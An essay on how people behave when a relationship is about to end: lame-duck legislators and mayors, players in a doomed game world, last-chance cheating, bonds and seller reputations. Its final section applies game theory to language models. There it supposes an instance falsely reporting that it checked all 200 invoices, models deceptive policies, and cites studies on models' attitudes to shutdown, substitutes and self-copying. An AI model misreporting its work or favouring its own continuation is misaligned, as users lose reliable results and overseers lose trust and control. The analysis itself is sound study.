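The studies of governors and mayors mostly compare different people. Fouirnaies and Hall instead followed the same people into their last term. They collected about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes from 14 US states where legislators can serve at least three terms. They measured how each legislator's work changed in the last term before the term limit, and compared this with the change among colleagues in the same chamber who could still run again.

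Their committee score gives one point for each committee on which a legislator sits, two for being its vice chair and three for chairing it.

| | Average | Change in the last term |
|---|---|---|
| Bills sponsored | 27 | 1.6 fewer (6%) |
| Committee score | 3.8 | 0.3 lower (8%) |
| Votes missed | about 10% | 2.7 percentage points more |

These reductions are modest. A legislator who cannot be re-elected still sponsors about 26 bills and attends nearly nine votes in ten. Party leaders' choices may also explain part of the decline in committee work, since they may prefer to give good committee seats to members who need to impress voters. Legislators have more control over whether they attend votes, and absences showed the largest relative change, rising by more than a quarter.

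Fouirnaies and Hall combined the three measures into one index, which fell by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much legislators typically differ from the average. The size of the fall depends on the comparison group. Colleagues who can still stand again are mostly newer legislators, who may be improving quickly as they learn the job, which would make a lame duck's performance look worse. When Fouirnaies and Hall compared legislators with equal experience across states, the fall shrank to 0.09. When they used legislators with equal experience in New York and Texas, which have no term limits, it grew to 0.41.

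The pattern across states supports the incentive explanation. The decline was larger in states with lifetime limits than in states where legislators can return after a break. It was also larger in legislatures that pay well, where members have more to lose. Legislators who reached a third term had been more productive than those who didn't, and this selection would have hidden some of the decline in a simple comparison of last-term legislators with everyone else.

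Instead of taking time off, legislators who do less visible work might be helping individual constituents, which Fouirnaies and Hall could not observe, or working another job. Geys and Mause (2016), in *The Limits of Electoral Control*, examine the second possibility with data on 910 members of the British House of Commons who served between 1997 and 2010. They note that earlier researchers have repeatedly found less parliamentary activity among members in their last term but have usually assumed that the members were taking time off.

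Geys and Mause examine how these members divided their time between parliament, leisure and outside work. They separate members who retired, changed career or lost their seat, because these groups have different reasons to change their behaviour. Members planning a new career can use their last years in parliament to prepare for it, which those about to retire don't need to do. A member who loses unexpectedly, like a CEO dismissed without warning, had no reason to slacken beforehand.

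### Votes in the last weeks of a term

The prospect of re-election might also affect which way politicians vote. Members who want to win a closely divided district have a reason to vote more moderately than they would like, and they lose that reason when they cannot run again.

Schönenberger (2024), in *Out of Office, Out of Step?*, looked for this change in the US House of Representatives. Elections take place in November, but new members don't take their seats until January. In between, the House often holds a lame-duck session, in which defeated members vote on the same bills as re-elected members.

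Schönenberger compared members who narrowly lost with members of the same party who narrowly won, because luck largely decides such close elections. He also measured how each member's behaviour changed from the regular session to the lame-duck session, so that lasting differences between members would not distort the result.

The losers moved towards the extremes, with Democrats voting more liberally and Republicans more conservatively, by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 (very liberal) to +1 (very conservative). This shift is about 17% of the distance between a narrowly defeated member and the successor from the other party. By this estimate, how a district's representative votes depends far more on who holds the seat than on whether that person has to worry about the next election.

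The losers might also have been voting in anger. But anger should be strongest after a surprising defeat, and the shift was larger among members for whom Schönenberger's model had predicted a close race. The losers missed a larger share of votes than the winners, by 4.5 percentage points. If they only turned up for issues they felt strongly about, their voting records could look more extreme without any change in their views. But accounting for the absences did not change the estimate.

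Fouirnaies and Hall found no such shift among state legislators. Most of the estimated last-term changes in interest-group ratings, which run from 0 to 100, were between zero and one point, and none was statistically significant. Schönenberger suggests that voters pay more attention to Congress than to state legislatures, so members of Congress have more reason to moderate their votes in the first place. Fouirnaies and Hall acknowledge that their method would miss changes in opposite directions within a party. If half the Republicans moved right and half moved left, the average would stay the same.

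Lame-duck sessions used to be much more important. Until the Twentieth Amendment abolished the practice in 1933, Congress regularly held a whole session after the election, with many defeated and retiring members still voting. Senator George Norris campaigned for about a decade to end it. One fear was that defeated members who needed a job would vote as the president wished in return for an appointment.

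In *Legislative Shirking in the Pre-Twentieth Amendment Era*, Jenkins and Nokken (2008) tested Norris's claims on the sessions from 1877 to 1933. They found little systematic evidence that departing members changed their behaviour significantly in their last terms. They also found that neither presidential influence nor the majority party's manipulation of the agenda was the major problem Norris had described.

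Their result need not contradict Schönenberger's. He studied members in close races, who had the strongest reason to compromise before the election and therefore the most to change after it. The departing members in the older sessions included people who were retiring. Voters tend to remove members who disagree with them, so some of those who last until retirement may have agreed with their voters all along and had little reason to vote differently once they were leaving. Most studies of retiring members of Congress likewise find no change in how they vote. Schönenberger notes that this may be partly because members decide to retire well before they announce it, so their behaviour has already changed by the time researchers start to measure it.

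### When an end stops a politician from pandering

So far, responding to voters has counted as good conduct, but voters sometimes want things that harm other people. A politician who needs their support may provide these things against his or her own judgement, which political scientists call pandering, while one who is about to leave office can stop doing so.

Aidt and Shvets (2010), in *Collective Decisions and Electoral Incentives*, describe how this can happen in a legislature. In a state with 100 equal districts, for example, a legislator might get her district a $10 million sports hall that is worth $4 million to its residents. Taxpayers across the state share the cost, so her district pays only $100,000 and gains $3.9 million, while the state as a whole loses $6 million. If every legislator does the same, each district pays $10 million in taxes for a hall worth $4 million.

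Some legislators in the model care only about their own district, and others care about the whole state. Voters want the first kind, because each district gains from its own hall whatever the other districts do. If holding office is valuable enough, a legislator who cares about the state will still ask for the hall to keep her seat. In her last term she no longer has to, so spending falls and the state is better off, though voters in her district would see this as a failure to represent them.

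Aidt and Shvets tested the model by tracing state payments to cities, counties, school districts and other local bodies in seven states between 1992 and 2005, then estimating how much reached each legislative district. Like Fouirnaies and Hall, they compared each legislator's last term with the same legislator's earlier terms. In the last term, the district received $14 less per resident, or about 4% of the total. Most of the fall was in money that legislators can influence, such as road spending and some school grants. Payments outside their control, such as welfare, did not change significantly.

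Laziness would produce the same fall, since a legislator who stops working hard will also bring home less money. Aidt and Shvets reasoned that if legislators were competing for a limited budget, a district should receive more when many legislators from other districts are in their last term and no longer trying. They found no sign of this. But the test could detect laziness only if the money lazy legislators fail to claim went to other districts, and the state might instead spend it on something else or collect less tax.

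Laziness is also hard to rule out because all seven states are among the 14 where Fouirnaies and Hall found that legislators do less in their last term. A legislator with a weaker position on committees may also be less able to obtain money for her district. The fall in total transfers shrank to about $2 per resident and was no longer statistically significant when Aidt and Shvets controlled for changes in each district's income and the age of its population. A fall of $9 in discretionary school funding remained among Democrats. The study therefore shows how a last term could improve a legislator's conduct, but is weak evidence that this happened.

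Portugal is a stronger example of politicians changing course without becoming lazy or greedy. A law that took effect in 2006 limits mayors to three consecutive terms. It first prevented mayors from standing in 2013, when it applied to 150 of them, about half the country's total. *Candid Lame Ducks* (Lopes da Fonseca, 2016) compares their municipalities with the others before and after these mayors entered their last term. Because these mayors were in at least their third consecutive term, the comparison mostly follows the same people from 2002 onwards.

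The lame-duck mayors cut day-to-day spending by 3.6% and the property tax rate by 0.013 percentage points. The tax cut saves the owner of a property with a taxable value of €100,000 €13 a year. A mayor who had stopped caring about the job, or wanted to enjoy its benefits while they lasted, would be unlikely to cut both spending and taxes.

Right-leaning mayors accounted for most of these changes. Lopes da Fonseca concludes that they had been spending more than they thought right to please voters, and stopped when they no longer needed votes. She suggests the same explanation could fit Besley and Case's governors. If American voters prefer small budgets, Democratic governors would have to hold spending down until their last term and could then spend as they wished. On this reading, lame ducks in both countries followed their own convictions, which differed, so their budgets moved in opposite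 directions.

Twenty-four of the Portuguese lame ducks resigned before the end of their term, usually in the year before the election, and their deputies took over. Nearly all of these deputies then ran for mayor. The deputies' spending and taxes were no different from those of other mayors who could stand again. This supports the view that the prospect of an election affected how mayors spent and taxed, since the deputies governed the same towns as the mayors they replaced and mostly came from the same party.

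Whether the Portuguese cuts were an improvement depends on whether one trusts the voters' judgement or the mayor's. Voters who had elected a mayor for his public services got fewer of them in his last term, but he may have thought the town could not afford them. The Brazilian case is clearer because no voter benefits when a mayor keeps money meant for schools or roads.

Politicians who follow their own convictions can also make elections more informative. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a term limit makes office less valuable by reducing the number of future terms. Politicians who can still stand again then have less reason to hide their real preferences, and voters can more easily remove those they disagree with. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off than no limit, even though nobody can hold the politician to account in the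 second term.

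## What restrains people who are about to leave?

State legislators in their last permitted term still attend nearly nine in ten votes, although voters can no longer punish them for absences. Some people who are about to leave behave well for their own reasons, such as attachment to colleagues or a dislike of cheating, while others do so because someone has made sure they still have something to lose.

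### A game world about to be erased

In December 2011 the Korean company XLGames opened a test version of ArcheAge, an online role-playing game in which thousands of people share one fantasy world. Players could fight, farm, trade and build houses. After about eleven weeks, the company deleted every character and everything the players owned, so the game's penalties for bad behaviour hardly mattered in the last few days.

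*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed the complete logs of a test of the game ArcheAge, about 275 million records of 81,174 players' actions. It looked in particular at murder, which in the game means killing a character of one's own race. Relative to permitted kills, murders were common at the start, became rarer, and grew more common again in roughly the last third of the test.

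Only 334 players, 0.4% of everyone who took part, committed a murder in the last two weeks. The share among those still playing must have been higher, since many had already left. Kang and colleagues sorted these 334 into four groups by their activities in the game. One group killed far more often at the end of the test than in the middle, so a few players seem to have changed as the end approached. Most did not, and the chat in team and guild channels did not become gloomier.

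Kang and colleagues also compared each player's last day with the same player's earlier days, both for players who stayed until the shutdown and for those who quit before it. Both groups largely stopped completing quests and raising their characters' levels, which mostly help in later play. Both groups sent more messages, and those who stayed also formed more parties with other players. Killing other players ranked sixth on the list of activities most likely to increase sharply on the last day among those who quit, but 48th among those who stayed.

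Neither group had much to fear from penalties on its last day, so a loss of incentives cannot explain the difference. Kang and colleagues suggest that the quitters had lost their attachment to the game, while those who stayed to the end felt some loyalty to it. This would be a selection effect. Some quitters may also have left because of a bad fight, without knowing that morning that they were playing for the last time. Those who stayed may have expected to meet again, because XLGames ran another closed test before releasing the game.

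### Generosity in old age

The players who stayed behaved much as the psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory would predict. According to the theory, people who feel that their time is short care less about goals that would benefit them later, such as learning skills or making useful contacts, and more about what is meaningful to them now, especially close relationships. If helping others is meaningful to them, a shorter horizon could make them more generous.

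Older people tend to be more generous. Sparrow et al. (2021) combined 16 studies with 1,581 participants and found that older adults scored 0.61 standard deviations higher on altruism than younger ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average older adult was more altruistic than about 73% of the younger adults. The studies' measures of altruism ranged from helping an experimenter put pamphlets together to answering questions about donations. Differences in income and education did not explain the gap.

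Larger reviews have found smaller effects. *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combined 46 studies and found that older adults were more prosocial by 0.31 standard deviations. Older people shared more than younger people but were not significantly more likely to help or comfort others. The age difference was significant only where the older group also had the higher socioeconomic status, which suggests that some older people give more because they can better afford it. *Age differences in prosociality across the adult lifespan*, which covers 103,829 people, also reports small effects.

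Age is only a rough stand-in for a short horizon. If having little time left made people more generous, the gap in generosity between older and younger adults should be widest for the very old. But Kara-Yakoubian (2021) reports in *Older adults exhibit more altruism than younger adults, meta-analysis finds* that this gap was smaller in studies whose older participants were over 70 than in studies whose older participants were 70 or younger. Charitable giving also drops among people aged 85 to 99. Declining health and savings could be hiding a continued rise in goodwill. These studies also compare different people at one time instead of following the same people through life, so today's older people may always have been more generous than today's young.

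*Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior* (2021) found that older adults donated more than younger people but favoured charities in their own country over international ones.

### The last chance to cheat

Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015), in *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, ran coin-flipping experiments that gave more than 2,500 people a total of over 25,000 opportunities to cheat with little or no risk of detection. The odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of a series than earlier in it.

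Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat at the End* describes an experiment in which people flipped a coin at home, guessed how it would land and reported whether they were right. Each correct guess earned a small cash prize. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but an honest group should report about 50% correct guesses. Some people were told to expect seven flips and others ten. Those expecting seven were fairly honest until the seventh flip, when two-thirds reported a correct guess. If half guessed wrong, about a third of them lied. Those expecting ten were still honest at the seventh flip and began to cheat at the tenth.

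Another experiment, which Effron describes in HR Magazine's *Are your employees seizing their last chance to cheat?*, used paid work. The researchers hired 327 assistants to do short tasks online and paid them for the time they claimed, while secretly timing them. Assistants overbilled for the seventh task by 42% more when they knew it was the last than when they knew three more would follow.

Cheating on the coin flips never carried a risk of retaliation, so a lost fear of retaliation can't explain it, though it can explain last-round defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Each lie was worth the same and equally safe, so a purely selfish person would have lied whenever there was something to gain.

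Effron and colleagues attribute the cheating to anticipated regret. Participants who are honest about an earlier flip can still cheat on a later one, but being honest about the last flip means giving up the money for good, and people expect to regret that. Statistical analysis of the participants' answers supported this explanation.

The researchers also tested whether people cheated at the end because they had run out of self-control, had grown used to the idea, or felt that their earlier honesty had earned them the right to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016) describes how they surprised people with an eighth flip after the supposedly final seventh. Cheating fell on the eighth flip, but it should have continued if any of these three explanations were right. Regret doesn't obviously explain the fall either, because the eighth flip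 could also have been a last chance to cheat. Perhaps people who had just cheated felt less need to do so again, or expected further surprises.

Effron and colleagues think the effect may be limited to series of fewer than about 20 opportunities. In longer series, many people start cheating before the end. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, asked 36 students to judge 100 times which side of a box held more dots, and paid them ten times as much for answering "right" as for "left". Nineteen of them eventually gave the better-paid answer every time, whatever they saw, starting on average around the 41st trial.

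A statistical review of 99 articles on dishonesty concluded that many of the field's results may not replicate. The experiments by Effron and colleagues were at least large, and the effect appeared with two different ways of cheating.

A short horizon may make people kinder to those they feel close to without making them more honest towards an organisation. This could explain why the coin flippers took small sums from researchers they would never meet, while older people were most generous to groups they belonged to. In ArcheAge, too, the players who stayed spent more of their last day with other people. This explanation is speculative, since the studies differ in many other ways, but if it is right, employers cannot count on goodwill alone to keep departing staff honest.

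### A bond that the leaver can lose

An employer can instead hold something valuable until the employee has left. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that police officers pay a bond on joining, receive interest on it every year, and get it back at retirement unless caught taking bribes. A pension that the officer forfeits for misconduct has the same effect.

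To deter a cheat, the bond must be at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a customs officer could take a $10,000 bribe in her last month and has a 25% chance of getting caught before the bond is due. If she keeps the bribe either way, the bond B deters her when

0.25 × B ≥ $10,000, so B ≥ $40,000.

Closer checks reduce the size of the bond needed. If the chance of getting caught were 50%, a $20,000 bond would be enough. An employer who can make only a few inspections should therefore concentrate them near the end of a contract, as Effron also recommends. For a two-week job, his co-author Keith Murnighan suggested the gentler approach of letting people go home at one o'clock on the last day, so that they would be less likely to reward themselves by cheating.

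Few new employees could pay a $40,000 bond on joining. The economist Edward Lazear showed in 1979 how wages can take its place. The firm pays workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are older, so anyone dismissed for misconduct loses the higher pay later. Suppose a worker produces $50,000 a year and earns $45,000 early in her career and $55,000 later. If the firm dismissed her with ten years left, she would lose $50,000 in extra pay, but with one year left she would lose only $5,000. Rising wages therefore deter misconduct least just before retirement, unless the firm also holds back a pension.

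Lazear used the same idea to explain mandatory retirement. A worker who earns more than she produces would like to stay on, so a firm that uses such wages to discourage misconduct in mid-career needs to set a retirement date, which everyone can then foresee.

A bond also gives the employer an incentive to accuse the employee falsely and keep the money. It deters only misconduct that is discovered before the payout. To deter slow damage, such as neglect of a research programme, the firm has to hold the money for years after the employee leaves, as it does when it requires a departing executive to keep shares in the company.

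### Someone else is watching

People who leave one job often want another, and a future employer's opinion can restrain them much as a bond does. If the customs officer in the example were applying for a job worth an extra $40,000 to her, she would lose as much by ruining her application as by forfeiting a $40,000 pension.

Some members of the US House of Representatives give up their seats to run for statewide office, such as senator or governor. In the second session of their last House term, they vote more like the other members of their party from the same state than they did in the first. A party can reward loyal members with support in the next campaign, which gives it some of the power of an employer who controls a worker's pension. The members may also be trying to please new voters, since a candidate for senator needs support from the whole state and not just one district.

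Either way, these members are adjusting to the people who can help them next, which may not benefit their old district. A party's rewards also don't influence members who want no further office. This matters for term limits, which would force out many politicians who have no higher office to move to.

In his Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Horizon problems in Congress?*, Dabros argues that last-term misconduct in Congress is less serious than most political scientists believe. Members who move on to other careers fear that future employers will punish opportunism. Those who retire still risk hostility from people in their district. Dabros calls this self-policing. He tested for it in six areas where earlier researchers had found members neglecting or abusing their office, including missed votes, foreign travel and overdrawn cheques at the House bank, and reports strong evidence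 of it.

Fouirnaies and Hall, by contrast, found that state legislators do somewhat less work in their last term. Both findings could be right if exposure matters. Newspapers follow members of Congress more closely than state legislators, and former members of Congress can hope for more valuable jobs. But this kind of self-policing depends on other people finding out, so it would not have stopped anyone from lying about a coin flip at home.

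### Organisations that outlive their members

The members of a firm or a club all leave eventually, but rarely at the same time. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that staggered departures can be enough to sustain cooperation among selfish people, even if each knows exactly when they will leave.

Suppose each member of an organisation serves for two years, the first as a junior and the second as a senior. A junior can do work that takes 3 points of effort and gives the senior 5 points of benefit. Seniors do no work. Members follow the rule that a junior works for a senior only if that senior did the same when he was a junior.

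A junior who works loses 3 points this year and gains 5 next year, when a new junior works for her. If she shirks, she loses nothing this year but gains nothing next year. Working leaves her 2 points better off, so she works. Nobody asks her to work in her final year, when she would have no reason to agree. The organisation avoids the last-round problem by expecting effort only from people who still have something to gain. Cremer concludes that it can make sense to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

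The rule works only if newcomers can find out what the senior did last year. They must also be able to refuse a senior who shirked and not have the refusal held against them. Finally, nobody can know when the organisation will end. If it is due to close in 2030, that year's junior will never have a junior of her own, so she will not work. The 2029 junior then has no reason to work either, and so on back to the present.

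Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that if members stay and overlap for long enough, an organisation can come close to any outcome that benefits them all.

The laboratory evidence is mixed. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-person organisations in which one member left at a time with others in which both left together. Newcomers in the overlapping groups paid attention to what had happened before they arrived, as the theory predicts, but this did not raise cooperation much. The paper reports "at best weak support" for the theory.

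Duffy and Lafky (2015), in *Birth, death and public good provision*, had more success with a public goods game like Andreoni's, in which groups of four gave tokens to a common pool. In the ordinary version, four people played twelve rounds together and stopped at the same time. In the other, one member left every three rounds and a newcomer took their place. Most people still played twelve rounds, and everyone knew which round would be their last.

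When exits were staggered, giving declined less over a player's twelve rounds, and players gave significantly more in their own last round. Cremer's mechanism cannot be the reason, because newcomers learned nothing about earlier rounds and so could not reward or punish anyone for what they had done. A selfish player would give nothing in either version. Conditional cooperators probably kept giving because the others still had rounds to play and could be expected to give too. When everyone reaches the last round together, each player has reason to suspect that the others will stop giving.

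In ArcheAge, people who left on their own behaved worse than those who left together, the opposite of what Duffy and Lafky found. But the ArcheAge quitters chose to leave, while Duffy and Lafky's players left at times set by chance. The comparison strengthens the case that the quitters' killings had more to do with the kind of people who quit than with leaving alone.

### Limiting a lame duck's power

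Even if nothing can give departing officials a reason to behave well, others can still limit the harm they can do. Schelker (2011), in *Lame Ducks and Divided Government*, argues that when a governor has reached a term limit, American voters elect a legislature in which the other party controls at least one chamber, so that the governor has to compromise.

Schelker examined 48 US states from 1975 to 2000. Government was divided about half of the time. Divided government was 9 to 15 percentage points more likely when the governor was a lame duck, even when he compared the same state in different years.

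Governors in a second or later term in states without term limits were no more likely than others to face a divided government, which suggests that voters had not just grown tired of a long-serving governor. Governors whose last term ended in defeat or voluntary retirement were no more likely to face one either. This fits Schelker's explanation, because voters know about a term limit in advance but can't be sure that a governor will lose or retire.

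The evidence is indirect, since Schelker infers voters' reasoning from election results. He also does not show that an opposing legislature makes lame ducks behave better. Such a legislature can block a governor's wasteful project but can do little to make a governor work harder. Divided governments have also tended to respond more slowly to budget shortfalls, so the protection has a drawback for voters.

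### Sellers who quit without notice

On eBay, buyers rate sellers after a purchase, and later buyers can see the ratings. A good record attracts customers, so a seller who cheats one buyer risks losing others. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% on average before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards.

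The risk of losing a good record deters cheating only if a seller plans to keep selling. Suppose a seller could make $2,000 by sending out shoddy goods but would lose $6,000 in later profits because of the bad ratings. She has good reason to be honest as long as she plans to stay in business. Once she decides to close her shop, the lost profits no longer count, and she is $2,000 better off if she cheats.

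*Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which each player meets one partner when young and another when old. A public record shows who has betrayed a cooperative partner. Selfish players may cooperate when young to keep a clean record for the second meeting, but they always defect when old.

Cabral and Hortacsu found a matching pattern among real sellers, who received negative ratings more often just before they quit than over their whole time on eBay. Some may have stopped making an effort because they had decided to leave, while others may have left because their business was already going wrong. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit, and that negative ratings arrived 25% faster after the first one, so a seller could end up quitting without having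 planned to.

The restraints that work elsewhere are missing when a seller is about to leave a marketplace that relies on ratings alone. Buyers can't tell that a seller with hundreds of good ratings will be gone next week, whereas voters know which term is a governor's last and employers usually know when a contract ends. The seller also has no deposit to forfeit and is dealing with strangers.

One remedy is to let owners sell a business together with its good name. An owner who is about to retire then has a reason to protect the name until the sale, because a damaged one fetches less. Li and Lukyanov credit this idea to the economist Steven Tadelis, who showed that trade in reputations can give people near the end of their careers much the same incentives as people at the start. The remedy depends on buyers being able to check what the name is worth before buying it.

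## Is a language model in a single conversation always in a final round?

An eBay seller who has decided to close her shop no longer needs good ratings. A language model may seem to be in the same position in every conversation. Its output depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Unless the developer adds a memory feature, the model begins each conversation with the same weights and no record of the last one.

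Suppose a user asks a model to check 200 invoices against her bank records. The instance, the running copy of the model that handles this conversation, checks 50 and reports that all 200 are correct. The user closes the window and finds the errors a month later. She can complain in a new conversation, but a different instance will answer, knowing only what she tells it, and she has no way to reach the one that misled her.

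### The case for a permanent final round

If an instance has nothing to gain or lose after a conversation ends, the user cannot reward or punish it for its last reply. We should therefore expect it to take any gain available at the user's expense in that reply. If both sides know in advance which reply will be the last, cooperation can also break down from the first reply.

The best support for this argument comes from work on reputation. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists eight conditions that a reputation system needs to keep its members honest. For example, members must persist over time, meet others repeatedly, remember what happened and be harmed by a bad reputation. People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body and can't exchange it. Hu and colleagues argue that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web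 browser, don't meet them.

They illustrate this with a "virtual jail". An operator writes into an agent's context that the agent has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may respond with apologies and promises to reform, but the lesson is lost once the operator clears the text, because the weights have not changed. The operator can also replace the agent with a fresh copy in seconds.

Hu and colleagues also cite a rule from the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund. Under this rule, people can keep helping strangers for the sake of reputation only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 4, the chance must be above 25%. The chance is zero for a model instance that nobody will meet again.

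An instance also lacks most of the restraints that keep people honest when they are leaving a job or community. It has no pension to lose, no next employer to impress and no neighbours who might find out. This is a strong reason to think that punishment after the conversation cannot deter it, but it would still need a reason to cheat.

### What would an instance gain by defecting?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one. Backward induction depends on such a gap, and it is hard to say what would create one in an ordinary conversation. An accountant who skips 150 invoices can go home early, but an instance of a language model has no free time to enjoy and earns no fee. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a proposal for how AI companies could make believable promises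 to their models, leaves open whether the concept of "want" applies to AI systems.

Experimenters usually get round this by assigning the model a goal. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026), for example, gives a 99% chance of another round after each one and sets the goal of maximising total long-run payoff. Such an experiment shows how well a model pursues an assigned goal, but not that it has a similar goal when it checks invoices.

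Training could also leave a model with something like goals of its own, and their content would then matter more than the length of the conversation. If an instance tends to do whatever makes it look successful, it gains by falsely claiming to have checked all 200 invoices, and the end of the conversation removes the risk of a complaint. If it tends to favour outcomes in which the user pays the right bills, the false claim makes those outcomes less likely, even though the bills fall due after the conversation. An instance can favour outcomes that come after it can no longer act, as people do when they write wills.

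Concern for later outcomes can be harmful. An instance that favoured some lasting result of its own might deceive the user to achieve it, as readily in the first reply as in the last.

The other assumptions behind backward induction often fail too. Most users don't say at the start which message will be their last, and few will stop cooperating because they expect that the model might. Conversations can also have consequences after they end, since developers may store them, search them for misconduct or use them in training. *The hidden cost of our lies to AI* points out that although individual conversations may reset, many end up in the training text of later systems. None of these consequences falls on the instance that held the conversation, so whether they count depends on who the player is.

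### Who is the player?

Forethought writes that "it's not clear what the relevant unit of an individual will be". The candidates it mentions are the weights, an instance with a particular prompt, and a larger system of many instances.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to something close to the instance, a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, and not to the abstract model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds two possibilities without choosing between them. A single conversation might host several minds in turn, if the model slips from its usual assistant character into another. Or one mind might take part in many conversations, wherever the same character is active.

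We can apply game theory to a language model without settling questions about minds, but we have to identify who makes the choice and who receives the payoffs. For a person these are usually the same, but for a language model they can differ. The instance produces the reply, all copies share the rule behind it, and much of the gain or loss goes to the company that developed the model.

### The instance: most replies are not the last

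Even an instance with no interest in anything outside its conversation is rarely in a known final round. Count one message from the user and the model's reply as a turn. If the chance of continuing is the same after every turn and the conversation lasts five turns on average, then

1/(1 − δ) = 5,

so δ = 0.8. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating throughout earns an expected 15 points, and defecting from the start earns 9. The threshold for cooperation at these payoffs is 0.5, so the instance has good reason to cooperate.

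Users often announce the last turn when it comes, for instance by writing "one last question". Cooperation can still survive in earlier turns. Suppose both sides learn at the start of each turn whether it is the last, and both defect if it is. A player who defects earlier gains two points immediately but loses two in every later turn except the last. With δ = 0.8, there are four such turns on average, so the player gives up eight points on average to gain two. But cooperation can unravel if the user says at the start that there will be exactly five questions.

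The user can also respond only to what she notices. She may stop trusting the model or check everything it writes, but in the invoice example she noticed nothing until the instance was gone. Suppose she has a chance p of noticing a defection immediately, and otherwise won't find out before the conversation ends. At δ = 0.8, a player who defects once can expect to lose 2 × 4 × p points later, which outweighs the two points gained only if p is above 25%. The chance might well be that high for a mistake in a sum that the user can check, but probably not for a false claim about 150 unread invoices.

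Some conversations have only one turn. When a company's program sends a model a single customer review and asks whether it is positive, the instance that answers is in a one-shot game. It has no later turn in which good work could be rewarded, so if it considered only its own interests within the conversation, it would have no reason to take care.

### The policy: the same choice in a thousand conversations

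All instances with the same weights share a policy, the rule by which the model responds to a given kind of situation. Their replies vary somewhat because the program that generates them usually picks each word partly at random. But if one instance tends to mislead users about unread invoices, the others will tend to as well.

Suppose a deception gains 1 point in each conversation and has a 1% chance of public exposure each time. A single instance will probably get away with it. Over 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one exposure is

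1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on the consequences of exposure. Suppose an honest conversation is worth 3 points and a deceptive one 4, but after the first exposure users trust the model so little that every conversation is worth only 1.

| | One conversation | 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 3,000 |
| Deceptive | 4 | about 1,300 |

The first exposure comes after 100 conversations on average, so the deceptive policy earns about 400 points by then and 900 afterward. An instance that considers only its own conversation gains by deceiving, but if all instances deceive, they lose more than half of the total.

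A smaller risk of exposure per conversation only postpones the problem. A one-in-a-million risk hardly matters over 1,000 conversations, but the chance of at least one exposure rises to 63% over a million.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out its intentions for the character of its model, Claude. The constitution describes Claude as being in an "unusually repeated game" because it interacts with so many people. A lie that seems justified in one conversation could therefore badly damage trust in Claude afterwards.

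Elsewhere they describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggest imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined, most senders are probably curious or concerned about safety, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Other tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse its help.

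The exercise with 1,000 users deals with uncertainty about who is asking and doesn't depend on later conversations. Suppose an answer is worth 1 point to each of 999 users, while the remaining user does 5,000 points of harm with it. Refusing is better by 4,001 points in total, or about four per conversation, so an instance that weighed only the likely effects of its own reply would also refuse. The repeated-game passage does depend on later conversations, because that is where trust is lost.

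Both passages describe what Anthropic wants. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always match their description, so the passages aren't evidence of how it behaves.

### Does an instance care about the others?

The repeated-game argument gives an instance a reason not to deceive only if the instance gives some weight to other conversations. An instance that gives them none could accept all the arithmetic above and still deceive, like a player in Andreoni's public goods game who knows that everyone would do better if they all gave but keeps the tokens anyway.

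Decision theorists disagree about whether copies this similar should each choose as if choosing for all of them. A copy that deceives can expect the others to do the same, but its reply doesn't cause theirs, and any trust that earlier copies have lost is gone before its conversation begins.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) offers some evidence on how models regard their copies. Hao and Ho told five models with publicly available weights about another running copy with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences. Fewer than 1% of the answers counted that copy as the model itself. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to a substitute, the models approved in 47% of answers if the substitute was identical and in 58% if it was an unrelated model, so they showed no special attachment to their copies.

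Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions.

| Version | Counts an identical copy as itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| "I am my weights" | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| "I am this running process" | 0% | 11% | 5% |

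A developer may therefore be able to influence whether a model identifies with one conversation or with everything its weights do. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites related work by Douglas and colleagues, who found that how a model's identity is framed can influence its behaviour. But Hao and Ho measured only stated choices in invented scenarios, none of which gave the model a chance to exploit a user. As a side effect of the training, versions that identified with their weights approved an unnecessary copy of themselves in 53% of answers, up from 15%.

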